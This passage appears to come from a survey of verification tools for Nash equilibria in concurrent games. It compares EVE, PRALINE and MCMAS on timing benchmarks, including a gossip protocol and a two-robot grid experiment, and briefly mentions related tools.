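| Voting | 7 | 8 | 576 | 33 | 2,160 | over 7,200 |
| Voting | 8 | 9 | 1,280 | 167 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |

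EVE is the fastest tool on these larger instances, but adding an eighth player still makes it 23 times slower on the gossip protocol. Its lead is larger when the tools check a property. For E-Nash on the gossip protocol with four players, EVE took 3.5 seconds and PRALINE took 548 seconds. PRALINE doesn't support E-Nash directly, so the experiment used the reduction with two extra players, which enlarges the game.

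Gutierrez and colleagues attribute EVE's speed partly to the suspect game being exponential in the number of players. But as shown earlier, the suspect game is exponential only if the transition table already is.

In another experiment, the tools gave different answers on larger versions of the earlier example with *call1* and *call2*. When the two states were merged, EVE found an equilibrium and PRALINE did not, because strategies in PRALINE depend only on the visited states. With 50 states and 800 edges, EVE took 656 seconds and PRALINE took 790. MCMAS considers only strategies without memory, so it also missed equilibria in some of the games where the states were separate.

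The third experiment put two robots in opposite corners of a grid with random obstacles. Each robot's goal was to reach the opposite corner, and the property to check was that they never occupy the same cell. Checking it took 1.6 seconds on average for a 4×4 grid and 22.5 seconds for a 5×5 grid. With a fifth row and column, each coordinate needs a third bit, and the automaton for the property has to compare the robots' positions bit by bit. The translation of formulas and programs into a parity game was the bottleneck, as expected from the theory.

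Other tools solve related problems. *A Tool for the Automated Verification of Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Games* describes a tool that checks whether given strategies form an equilibrium when the players' goals are written in the branching-time logic CTL. UPPAAL can find approximate equilibria by simulation, and PRISM-games, which handles games with chance, has more recently added support for equilibria. EVE still seems to be the newest tool for pure equilibria in deterministic concurrent games with LTL goals.
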